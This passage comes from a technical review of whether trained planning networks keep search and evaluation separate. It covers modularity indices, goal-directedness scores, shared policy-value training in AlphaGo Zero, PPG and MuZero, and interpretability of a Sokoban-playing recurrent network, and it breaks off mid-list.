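In experiments on image models, Saha and colleagues tried to separate the exact content of a picture of a digit from the category of digit it shows. This should be impossible, because anything that identifies the content also identifies the category, and the method found no double dissociation. It did separate content from artistic style in the same images. These experiments measured which images lie close together in each subspace but did not remove the subspaces, so they show what the subspaces encode, not what the models depend on. Some of the maps also had condition numbers of around 10,000, which is a loose limit on stretching, though Saha and colleagues report that successful separations did not depend on such extreme maps.

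The residual is a more serious complication. Removing it from the motion and colour networks lowered performance by about 0.15 on both tasks, so it contains or supports something that both tasks use. The index doesn't include this, so two functions could score well while sharing most of their machinery. In a chess network, facts such as which pieces are under attack would probably end up in the residual, since search and evaluation both need them. This wouldn't necessarily prevent anyone from changing the evaluation, but a high score doesn't prove that the two functions are self-contained parts.

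### Rebuilding a network from its parts

Removing a part shows what depends on it. Another approach is to check whether the parts can replace the whole. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, divide a classifier into one component for each class. They freeze its weights and learn which units each component needs, and the component with the highest score then determines the answer. They count a network as decomposable if it meets three conditions:

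- The rebuilt classifier disagrees with the original on at most 10% of difficult inputs, meaning the fifth of inputs on which the original came closest to choosing another class.
- No two components have an overlap above 0.5. The overlap is the number of units they share divided by the number that at least one of them uses.
- Each component is at least 30% smaller than the original.

A small language model that sorts text into 14 categories passed. The rebuilt version disagreed with it on 5.2% of difficult inputs, the largest overlap between components was 0.36, and each component kept half the units. The same type of model failed at sorting news into four categories, with 21% disagreement. Two image classifiers failed in every configuration that Lee and colleagues tried, because the components had to share more units to preserve the classifiers' decisions.

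The structural conditions keep a method from passing if it matches the original network's outputs without separating the network into distinct parts. One standard method of removing weights produced components that disagreed with the original on fewer than 1% of difficult inputs, but their overlap was 0.994, so every class was using practically the same network.

Even so, the limit of 0.5 is generous. Two components that each keep half the units can share two-thirds of them and still pass. Two halves picked at random would have an expected overlap of about a third, only slightly below the 0.36 in the successful case. So the components are distinct in the sense that they are little more alike than random halves, but the most similar pair still shares over half its units.

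Lee and colleagues attribute the failures in vision to image models spreading information over shared features. Their masks keep or remove whole units, so they would miss a split that appears only after a rotation. Saha and colleagues found such splits between content and style in many image models. The main exception was a family of models that includes ResNet, one of the two models Lee and colleagues tested. Lee and colleagues also tested a different separation, between recognizing one class and recognizing another, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

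Dividing a network by its answers would be the wrong approach for planning, because the component for each move could contain its own mixture of search and evaluation. The focus on difficult inputs remains useful, because in most chess positions a damaged network might still find an obvious recapture, and the harm would appear only where two moves were nearly equally good.

### Measuring goals from behaviour

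How strongly a system pursues a goal can vary independently of whether that goal is a separate part of the system. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a score for this strength, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It measures how much better than chance someone can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal with some level of competence.

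Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The goal is worth 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The model of its behaviour makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(β × expected value), where β represents how reliably the mouse picks the better action. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction sets β to ln 2, which gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability assigned to what the mouse does is then

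0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Guessing gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two actions.

We can't tell from a policy alone whether a mouse has strong preferences that it follows loosely or weak ones that it follows closely. Choosing the best β for each goal makes this difference irrelevant, because doubling every value in the goal halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged. But β can also be negative, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time still scores 0.19 for the same goal. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument includes a similar agent, which reliably does what it dislikes. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that adding a sign to the score would distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it.

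The score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. If a system's goal can be to perform the exact actions it performs, then any system that always acts the same way in the same situation is perfectly predictable. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goals in terms of the text it produces. In a grid world, they trained agents to reach any of several squares and then looked for the goal that best predicted each agent's behaviour. The agents went to the nearest squares, so they appeared to have a narrower goal than the one they were trained on.

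*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Some of its counterexamples are weaker than they seem. In one, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so every action is equally good and the mouse scores zero however much it wants cheese. But MacDermott and colleagues already treat the score as evidence of a goal, and the mouse's behavior in that grid gives no evidence either way.

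The objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and all three goals fit the same run. Researchers can distinguish some of these goals by changing the situation, for example by swapping the cheese for other food, but there is always a more specific goal to consider. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. This is true of the mouse's 0.19, which has to be calculated relative to a chosen goal and a chosen set of outcomes.

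They also extended the argument to a network's internals, but with weaker evidence. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained a probe to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The probe did no better than chance, and they concluded that networks do not directly encode goals. However, sorting points into two groups is hardly a goal, and raw weights are hard to classify because networks with very different weights can compute the same function. Running each network on a few examples could have revealed its task.

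Neither side of this dispute settles whether a goal is separable. The measure depends only on behaviour, so a chess engine and a dictionary listing the engine's moves would have the same score, even though only the engine has an evaluation function that someone could replace. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply the measure to goals defined over a network's hidden states. That would take the network's internals into account, but showing that a goal was a separate part would still require an intervention.

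### Dissociations without modules

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether a double dissociation shows that a system has modules. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, damaged a network that pronounces words by way of their meanings. Some damaged versions had more trouble with abstract words and others with concrete words, although the network had no separate components for the two. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, report that damage near the letters mainly affected abstract words and damage near the meanings mainly affected concrete ones, but that random damage in either place could have the opposite effect.

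Malharin and colleagues found the same thing in a simpler network, which connects letters directly to 113 features of meaning. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each to serve as 100 simulated patients, and removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections at random. When they damaged the connections from letters to meanings, most patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage a few did worse on concrete words. An experimenter who studied one patient of each kind would find a double dissociation, even though both had damage to the same set of connections.

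*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* explains results like these as the two tails of a bell curve. Random damage has varied effects, and anyone who compares the most extreme cases will find opposite patterns. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, disagrees about how widely this applies. He argues that fully distributed networks produce only single dissociations if they are large enough that individual units don't act as modules, and if the comparison controls for confounds such as word frequency. Without that control, damage throughout such a network can produce a genuine double dissociation between common words with irregular pronunciations and rare words with regular ones. He thinks Plaut's result doesn't contradict this conclusion and that the disagreement is mostly about terminology.

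Saha and colleagues' index is less vulnerable to chance than a comparison of two patients, because none of their random maps came close to the trained one. It also excludes another misleading pattern that Bullinaria describes, in which two tasks draw on one resource at different rates. Suppose light damage reduces accuracy from 100% to 90% on task 1 and 60% on task 2, while heavy damage reduces it to 30% and 50%. The lightly damaged system does better on task 1 than on task 2, and the heavily damaged one does the reverse, which looks like a double dissociation. The intended drops are 0.7 for task 1 and 0.4 for task 2, but the heavy damage also causes a collateral drop of 0.5 on task 2, so the index is zero. It will be zero whenever one form of damage is worse for both tasks.

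A reliable dissociation can still mislead people about what the parts do. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) applied the methods of brain science to a simulated chip from an early games console. Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game.

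If disabling one transistor stopped only *Donkey Kong* and disabling another stopped only *Space Invaders*, the pair would score a perfect 1 on the index. But the chip has no part dedicated to *Donkey Kong*, only transistors that perform simple operations, such as addition, which the games happen to use differently. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and suggest that lesions would be more informative if experimenters could make the chip perform one operation at a time. By the same reasoning, a part of a chess network that is necessary for long combinations but not for quiet positions need not be a search routine, because it might instead recognize a kind of position common in combinations.

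Davies argues in *Double Dissociation* that going from a double dissociation to separate modules is an inference to the best explanation, and that other explanations are possible. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on what else could explain it. Researchers can test many of the alternatives directly in a trained network, which is rarely possible in a patient with brain damage. For instance, they can repeat the ablation with random subspaces of the same size or on new kinds of position.

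### When one function uses the other

Search and evaluation are also related differently from the tasks in these experiments. A network can report motion or colour without using its evidence about the other, but a search has to use an evaluation. Damage to the evaluation should therefore harm the choice of move even if search and evaluation are perfectly separate.

We can make this exact with Plaat's small chess example, in which a program chooses among three moves by looking up scores for nine final positions. We treat scoring a final position and choosing the best move as the two tasks, and assume that a program missing a part picks a move at random.

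| Part removed | Drop in correct scores | Drop in correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation (every score becomes 0) | 1 | 2/3 |
| Search | 0 | 2/3 |

The intended drops are 1 for scoring and 2/3 for choosing a move. The larger collateral drop is also 2/3, so the index is 2/3 − 2/3 = 0. This is the lowest possible score, even though the program is a very clear example of separability, since a programmer can replace its evaluation by changing one label.

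Saha and colleagues report a counterpart to this case in trained networks. In one of their task pairs, the first task is to compare two stimuli shown together, and the second is to compare two stimuli separated by a delay. The second task contains the first and also requires memory. The best index for this pair was 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.000 in tanh networks. They classify the pair as not modular, which is correct by their definition. But the index doesn't show whether the networks keep memory separate from comparison, because damage to the comparison would harm both tasks either way.

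In planning networks, search and evaluation may each depend on the other. A chess position can be winning only because of a forced checkmate three moves away, so a good estimate of who is winning may require look-ahead. If removing the search makes the estimate worse, the network might have mixed the two functions together, or it might have a separate evaluation that normally receives the results of the search.

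### What a fitting test would measure

One solution is to choose tasks that need only one of the two functions. Imagine an agent that collects red and blue objects and prefers red. In one test, both objects are a single step away, so the choice depends on the agent's preference and requires no planning. In another, there is only one object, behind several walls, so the agent has to plan a route but doesn't have to choose between colors. The experimenter can remove only the preference by replacing the scores for red and blue with their average. Setting the evaluation to zero might instead leave the agent with no reason to collect anything. If the two functions are separate, averaging the scores should make the agent choose at random in the first test without impairing it in the second, while damage to the search should impair it only in the second. The ordinary index would then apply.

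That result would show that the agent can lose either ability alone, but not that the search uses the preference. The agent could have one mechanism for nearby objects and another, with separate preferences, for distant ones. To check this, the experimenter could put both objects behind walls and swap their scores. If the search uses those scores, the agent should now take an efficient route to the blue object.

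Exchanging values also gives the right result for the chess program. Replacing the scores labelled "value" with those labelled "material" changes its move from 2 to 1, as it should. Over many positions, a researcher could record how often a network makes the move that the proposed search would choose with the new scores. This measure is called interchange intervention accuracy in work on causal abstraction, and it would be 1 for the chess program. It needs a baseline, because a network that ignored the change would still make the predicted move whenever the old and new scores favour the same one, so it is best to count only positions where they favour different moves.

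Researchers would also need to look at intermediate steps. If search and evaluation are separate, changing the scores should not change how the network represents the consequences of each move, at least for the moves it was already considering. A practical search may then explore different moves, since even a classical engine uses its scores to decide which lines to spend more time on. A fair test would allow for this by comparing the network with a search that adapts in the same way.

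Saha and colleagues did not apply their index to search and evaluation, and Lee and colleagues tested only classifiers. Measuring how much information a policy and a value function share would not substitute for the index, because a network can encode information without depending on it, as the motion and colour directions showed. Networks with a policy head and a value head would suit the index, since they already have two outputs that an experimenter can score. A low score would need careful interpretation, because the value head may itself depend on the results of planning.

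## What happens when policy and value are trained in one network?

When a policy head and a value head share a trunk, training either head changes the features that both use. Giving each head its own network prevents this and often improves performance, but the policy network still contains plenty of information about value.

### One loss for two heads

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had one network for suggesting moves and another for predicting the winner. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, does both with a single network. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the network's loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce:

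loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the value head's prediction, and z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The policy head gives move a the probability p(a), and the tree search gives it the probability π(a). The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner, and the second, which counts equally, penalizes move probabilities that differ from the search's. The last term is a small constant times the sum of the squared weights, which discourages large weights.

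Training calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights in each head affect only that head's own term in the loss. A weight in the trunk affects both terms, so its update is the sum of the changes that the two terms would produce separately.

These two demands can conflict. Suppose the trunk has one unit, with activation h = 0.4. The value head outputs v = h, and the policy head gives move A a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2h)), or about 0.69. The player won, so raising h lowers the value term of the loss, at a rate of 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2. But the search gave move A a probability of 0.5, so raising h increases the policy term, at a rate of 2 × (0.69 − 0.5) = 0.38. Because the value term changes faster, training raises h, which moves the probability of A further from 0.5. Researchers call this *interference*.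 A second trunk unit could remove the conflict, because each head could then rely on a different unit.

The tree search runs outside the network, as ordinary code that uses the rules of Go to work out the position after each move. In training, it runs 1,600 simulations before each move is played. Each simulation follows moves that have led to good positions so far, or that the policy head favours and the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, v, and the search includes v in the running average for each move that led there. The more often the search visits a move, the higher that move's π.

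Training treats the search's output, π, as a fixed target, so no gradient passes through the search. The value head still influences the policy head by guiding the search. If the value head overrates some kind of position, the search visits such positions more often, and the policy head learns to recommend moves that lead to them. This would happen even if the two heads were in separate networks.

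### What a shared trunk was worth in Go

Silver and colleagues compared shared and separate networks by training four versions on the same set of self-play games. Each version used either one network for both policy and value or two separate networks, with one of two layer designs. Combining the networks added about 600 Elo points, and a player with that advantage should win about 97% of games. It also reduced the error in predicting winners but made move predictions slightly less accurate.

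The loss of accuracy could result from interference, but it is weak evidence that the policy got worse. The test measured accuracy against human professionals' moves, which are not always the best. In another experiment, a network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero soon beat the program trained on human games.

The gain in Elo also has more than one cause. Each program had five seconds per move, and running one network takes less time than running two, so the search could examine more positions. DeepMind (2017) mentioned only this efficiency when it announced the change. Silver and colleagues thought the more important cause was that the two objectives pushed the network towards a common representation with several uses. A match with an equal number of simulations per move would show how much of the gain came from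 the representation.

A larger version of the network reached 3,055 Elo without any search, by always playing the move its policy head rated most probable. That was close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion in 2015. With search, it reached 5,185. The 2,130-point difference is the combined effect of adding search and the value head, because playing straight from the policy head uses neither.

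### Why researchers separated the networks

Many reinforcement learning systems have no tree search. The policy, or *actor*, chooses the actions, and the value function, or *critic*, is used only during training. Training compares what followed an action with the critic's prediction to estimate the action's *advantage*, which is how much better it is than what the policy does on average. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a popular algorithm of this kind, also limits how far each update can change the policy.

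*Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) identified two drawbacks of sharing one network between the policy and the value function. The two training objectives can interfere with each other, however carefully researchers weight them. Both objectives also have to use the same data the same number of times, although value training benefits from many more passes than policy training does.

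Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, it trains separate policy and value networks. After every 32 rounds, it runs an auxiliary phase in which the policy network also learns to predict value, using an extra head. A penalty keeps the action probabilities close to what they were before the auxiliary phase began. The agent never uses the extra head's predictions. The head is trained only to give the policy network's trunk useful features.

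PPG learned faster than PPO in nearly all of the 16 video games in Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. A single-network version, which blocked the value gradient from reaching the trunk during the policy phase but not during the auxiliary phase, did almost as well. So most of the benefit came from controlling when value training could change the trunk, and two sets of weights were not essential.

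Separating the networks without an auxiliary phase failed in the same study. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) reports that the separate PPO networks did drastically worse than the shared one and showed no sign of progress on many games. Raileanu and Fergus think the policy network suffered from the lack of value gradients. The policy objective gives a sparse and noisy signal, while predicting value gives a denser one, which helps a network learn useful features from images. Cobbe and colleagues note that sharing is often unnecessary when the input is simpler than an image. The policy may therefore need value training mainly to learn to recognize what is on the screen, rather than because it needs an evaluation to choose actions.

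A later result makes the lack of value gradients a less convincing explanation. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) also trained fully separate PPO networks on Procgen. These outperformed the shared network on both training levels and new ones, even when the shared network had four times as many parameters. A policy network can therefore learn these games from images without any value gradients. However, the training schedule differed as well as the architecture. The separate actor made one pass over each batch of data and the separate critic made nine, while the shared network made three. A poor schedule may therefore have contributed to the earlier failure.

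Other methods still passed information between the separate networks. In *DNA* (2022), for example, the policy network learns to reproduce the value network's estimates while a penalty keeps its policy nearly unchanged.

### The same move with a different value

Another reason Raileanu and Fergus separated the networks is that two states can have the same best action but different values. In the Procgen game Ninja, the agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal that is always to its right. They compare two levels that begin with essentially the same scene but have different backgrounds. A PPO agent takes 24 steps to finish one and 50 to finish the other. The best first move is the same in both, but the longer level has a lower starting value because the agent discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, for example, the starting values are about 7.9 and 6.1.

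The opening scene doesn't show how long the level is, so to predict the value, a network has to recognize the level, perhaps from the colour of the background. A policy that shares these features may come to depend on them and then do badly on levels it hasn't seen.

Raileanu and Fergus therefore used separate networks and trained the policy network to predict advantages instead of values. Moving right can have the same advantage in both levels, regardless of their lengths. With PPO's score set to 100, their basic method scored 131.0 on training levels and 162.3 on new ones. PPG, which puts value features into the policy network, did better on training levels (144.5) and worse on new ones (152.2), as their account predicts.

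These two methods differ in several ways, but tests on four of the games isolated some of the causes. Performance on new levels fell when the policy network predicted values instead of advantages, even though the critic remained separate. It also fell when a single network predicted both. Value prediction seems to make a policy generalize less well.

In Raileanu and Fergus's method, the policy network no longer estimates how good the whole situation is, but it is explicitly trained to estimate advantages, which are evaluations of actions. The network that chooses actions therefore still evaluates them.

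### What the separated networks encode

Garcin and colleagues measured what the actor and critic each learn when they no longer share a trunk. They used *mutual information*, which is the amount that one variable reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

H is entropy. The mutual information is zero if X and Y are independent. If you can always tell from a network's activations which of two equally likely actions is best, the activations contain one bit of information about the best action.

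Their example is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. It accepts or rejects each part and earns more for a correct decision than for a mistake. Accepting a defective part ends the episode early. Levels differ in the specifications, number and order of the parts.

The actor's decision depends only on whether the current part is good, while the critic's estimate depends on how many parts are left. If each correct decision earns one point, there is no discounting and three parts remain, an agent that always decides correctly will earn three more points whether the next part is good or defective. An actor limited to the critic's representation couldn't distinguish good parts from defective ones, and its best policy would be to reject every part so that the episode didn't end early.

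From this, Garcin and colleagues argue that one representation generally can't be optimal for both the actor and the critic. The argument depends on their definition of an optimal representation, which must allow the best possible performance and have as few distinct states as possible. With at most ten parts, the actor needs two states and the critic needs ten. A shared representation needs up to 20, one for each combination. It would support perfect decisions and predictions, and would fail only the requirement to have as few states as possible.

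A shared trunk has to carry the information that both the actor and the critic need, which matters if the trunk is small or if the extra information leads to overfitting. But the trunk could represent the quality of the part in one direction and the number of parts left in another, and an experimenter could then edit either one alone. So a shared trunk can meet the different needs of the actor and critic and still keep the two kinds of information separate.

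Garcin and colleagues also proved a limit on overfitting. The difference between an agent's average reward on its n training levels and on all levels is at most

√(2D² × I(Z; L) / n)

where Z is the actor's representation, L is the level and D limits the range of possible values. A representation that reveals nothing about the level guarantees that the agent does no worse on new levels than on its training levels. The formula gives only an upper limit, so an actor that can identify its level may still generalize well.

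The next table gives their results for PPO on Procgen. Z is the representation at one time step and Z′ the representation at the next. The percentages are changes relative to a shared trunk.

| Information about | What a high score allows | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, I(Z; L) | Identifying the training level | −20% | +35% |
| Value, I(Z; V) | Predicting future reward | +37% | +41% |
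| Action, I((Z, Z′); A) | Identifying the action between two steps | +23% | −48% |
| Next step, I(Z; Z′) | Telling consecutive steps from unrelated ones | −96% | +324% |

The separate networks specialized much as one would expect on an assembly line. The actor kept more information about actions and less about the level, while the critic did the reverse. But value information rose in both, by nearly as much in the actor as in the critic, so separating the networks did not remove it from the policy.

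This is surprising because the two networks shared no weights and nobody trained the actor to predict value. The critic could affect the actor only through the advantage estimates used to train it. Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The actor might have learned from these estimates to extract value information, or the estimates might have led the agent to situations where the screen contains more information about value.

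The evidence favours the second explanation. After separation, the observations themselves contained more information about value. The actor's representation captured 90.1% of that information, compared with 89.3% for the shared trunk, a difference well within the margin of error. By contrast, the share of information captured about the level fell from 65.2% to 52.3%.

A trunk that simply preserved most of the image would also preserve most of the value information in it, so the actor's 90% is not evidence that the policy evaluates its situation. As with McGrath and colleagues' probes, only an intervention could show whether the agent uses that information.

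Other experiments confirmed that separate networks can influence each other through the data the agent collects. Garcin and colleagues added an objective called MICo, which arranges the critic's representation according to differences in value. This usually made the agent's observations contain more information about value, and it made PPO perform worse on Procgen. Training the actor to predict advantages had no clear effect on its own, but the two changes together sharply improved performance.

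When policy and value are trained in separate networks, one can also fail before the other. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, trained PPO agents with separate actors and critics on Atari games and simulated robots. In the game Phoenix, long training eventually left the units in the actor's last hidden layer inactive, so the actor gave the same action probabilities whatever was on the screen. The critic's representation was still varied then. This is half of a double dissociation, but it occurred between networks that were separate from the start. In most of the environments, the critic's representation also deteriorated after the policy got worse and rewards became rarer, so the separation was incomplete.

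### A world model shaped by reward

AlphaGo Zero's search uses the rules of Go to determine what each move leads to. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, has to learn this. It matched AlphaZero at chess, Go and shogi, and also learned to play Atari games.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes MuZero's three learned functions. The first turns the current observation into an internal state. The second takes an internal state and an action and predicts the reward and the next internal state. The third gives a policy and a value for any internal state. The tree search is still separate code, but it explores the internal states that these functions produce.

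MuZero trains the functions by running its model through several steps of actions from real play and comparing the predicted reward, value and policy with their targets at each step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the predicted transitions have no target of their own. Training doesn't compare the next internal state with what really happened, so the model learns about consequences only as far as they help it predict rewards, values and moves.

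Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide a theory of such models. A common calculation in reinforcement learning updates a value function v by looking one step ahead:

updated v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

E is the average over the policy's actions and the possible next states s′. Two models are *value equivalent* if they produce the same result for every policy in one chosen set and every function v in another.

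Value-equivalent models can predict different outcomes. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a red room worth 4 or a blue room worth 0. A model in which the action always leads to a green room worth 2 gives the same average, so a planner could use either this model or an accurate one. If the goal changes so that the red and blue rooms are each worth 6 and the green room is worth 0, the true average is 6 but the model predicts 0. Even with the correct new value for every room, a planner using this model would avoid what may be the best action, because the model is wrong about where the action leads.

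Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies and value functions to the chosen sets leaves fewer equivalent models, until only the true one remains. In an environment with ten states, two actions and known rewards, a table of transition probabilities has 180 free numbers. If a model must be right for two sufficiently different policies and five independent value functions, as many as 100 free numbers can remain. With ten independent value functions, none remain. According to He and colleagues, a follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), showed that reducing a simplified version of MuZero's loss to zero would make the model equivalent in a closely related sense.

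In practice, MuZero's model falls well short of this. Jinke He and colleagues trained 20 or 30 agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They used each agent's model to predict the total reward from sequences of actions and compared these predictions with the true totals. Predictions for the agent's own policy were accurate over a few steps, but errors grew over longer sequences and were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In the first two tasks, models from early in training gave poor estimates of how well the same agents' later, better policies would perform.

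He and colleagues then tested whether the model could support a search without the learned policy's guidance. They gave every action an equal prior probability and replaced the value head's estimates with random play inside the model. The search failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. It worked somewhat in the pole task, but much less well than a search with the true rules. When the policy guided the search again, planning did better than the policy alone in the pole and landing tasks, but not in Breakout. They concluded that, besides saving time, the policy keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate.

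MuZero's search therefore depends on the reward in two ways. Its model represents the consequences that mattered for the reward in training, and its policy directs the search towards actions that earned that reward. The tree search code would work with any goal, but it would rely on a model and policy learned for the old one. This conclusion about new goals is an inference, because the experiments by He and colleagues kept the reward fixed and varied only the policy. The inference is fairly safe, since a new goal would often require the unfamiliar actions that the model predicts worst. A model trained to predict what the agent will see next should depend less on the reward. So should successor features, which predict the future in a way that allows the reward to change.

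### What heads can reveal

Heads are useful because researchers know what each output is supposed to mean. In AlphaGo Zero, a programmer could replace the value head's number with another score, such as the expected margin of victory, and the search would favour moves with a high average on that score. The policy head would still assign high probabilities to moves suited to winning by any margin. The policy head's influence on each move shrinks as the search visits that move more often, so a long enough search could largely overcome it. More simulations would not help MuZero in the same way, because they can't correct its learned model.

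This makes the evaluation partly replaceable in the program as a whole. But only the search uses the new score, so this doesn't show that the network's own policy contains an evaluation that can be replaced.

Researchers also can't infer much from whether the heads agree. AlphaGo Zero's policy head learns to copy a search that uses the value head, so the two should often favour the same moves even if neither uses the other's output. When heads disagree, as those of the chess program Leela sometimes do, the reason may be that the policy head was trained to match the search's move choices while the value head was trained to predict who won.

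Interference, the effect two objectives have on each other when they train the same weights, is an equally poor guide to how the finished network works. It depends on how researchers weight the objectives and when they let each gradient update the shared weights. Two objectives that conflict early in training can end up using separate directions in the trunk, and two objectives can cooperate throughout because both heads use exactly the same features.

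Researchers can't tell from the policy and value heads whether the shared trunk plans, even though AlphaGo Zero's network plays at a high level without its tree search. To find out, they have to look for representations of future moves in the trunk's activations and test whether altering them changes the move the network chooses. The clearest cases are networks that never had an external search, since any planning they do has to happen inside the network.

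## How does a Sokoban network plan, and where are its values?

Researchers have worked out much of how one small network plans in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. They found its plans easily but found no separate set of values. The activation that marks a box's next move also determines how strongly the network favours that move.

### A planner with no built-in search

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and has to push every box onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there, and a single push can make a level unsolvable.

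Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid. They gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. They used actor-critic training, in which the same network produced both the policy and a value estimate. After a billion steps, it solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. A system with a built-in procedure for simulating future moves solved 84%.

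The design is called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), and its activations keep the layout of the board. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers with 32 *channels* each, and every channel is a grid with one activation per square. A *kernel* is a small block of weights that determines how the activations around a square in one channel affect that square in another. The network applies the same kernel at every square. Before each move, it runs through its three layers three times, and each run is called a *tick*. Activations carry over from tick to tick and from move to move, so the network can keep developing a plan while it acts.

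Guez and colleagues looked for planning in the network's behaviour. Its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes, although it had trained on levels with four. It also solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels when they gave it up to ten extra steps to process the opening position. A lookup table of moves would not benefit from extra time. But a network might use that time for something other than comparing possible futures, so behaviour alone could not show whether the network was planning.

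### Reading plans from the activations

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) required a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent will next push a box off it and from which direction the agent will next step onto it, with "never" as a possible answer to either. Each probe used only one layer's 32 activations at that square, yet it far outperformed probes that used the board itself.

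If we draw the predictions for a whole board as arrows, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow over successive ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several grow at once. The network also revises some routes. In one level, it began with an obvious but impossible route, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues took such revisions as signs of evaluation, but they tested for evaluation less directly than for the other two requirements.

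To test whether the plans affect behaviour, they built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could reach its target by a short or a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they edited the last layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level in 98.8% of cases, and the box took the long route in 80.6%. With vectors from untrained probes, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

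So the plans control behaviour. But the experiment can't distinguish a change of plan from a change of preference, because marking a route "never" could mean that the network won't use it or that the network rates it badly.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. On hard levels, editing the predicted direction changed a box's next move as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. The difference arose partly because the network resisted pushes that would obviously trap a box.

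In an almost empty level, researchers edited the network for four steps to make it push a box along a roundabout route. It followed that route during the edits, then switched to a simpler one with fewer turns when they stopped. The edits had changed the current plan without changing whatever makes the network prefer simple routes.

The network had also learned to take extra time for planning. It often walked in circles at the start of a level, although every step reduced its reward, and its plans changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. About three-quarters of the circles disappeared when the network had extra computing time before its first move.

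Taufeeque and colleagues found no representation of the value of each plan. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. When they later studied the network's weights, their findings differed.

### One box, two equal routes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues partly reverse-engineered the same network in *Interpreting learned search* (2025). They published the final version of the paper at a 2026 conference as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

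They examined all 96 channels and classified 59 of them as *path channels*. In a box-down channel, for example, a high activation at a square means the agent will push a box down from there. Other path channels represent the agent's own movements or combine several directions. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term ones cover up to about 50. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times. It stores the later push in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term one after the earlier push is over.

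Suppose a box has a target below it and to its right, with open floor between them. The agent can push the box down and then right, or right and then down, so the network has to choose between two routes.

1. Kernels that read the board start a path at each end. They mark "down" and "right" moves leading away from the box, and moves that would bring a box to the target. By the second tick, parts of both routes are visible, and the down and right channels are about equally active at the box's square.
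2. *Plan-extension kernels* lengthen the paths. Some copy an activation to the next square in the same direction, forwards or backwards. Others pass it to a channel for a different direction, which makes a turn. The straight kernels have larger weights, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go straight on.
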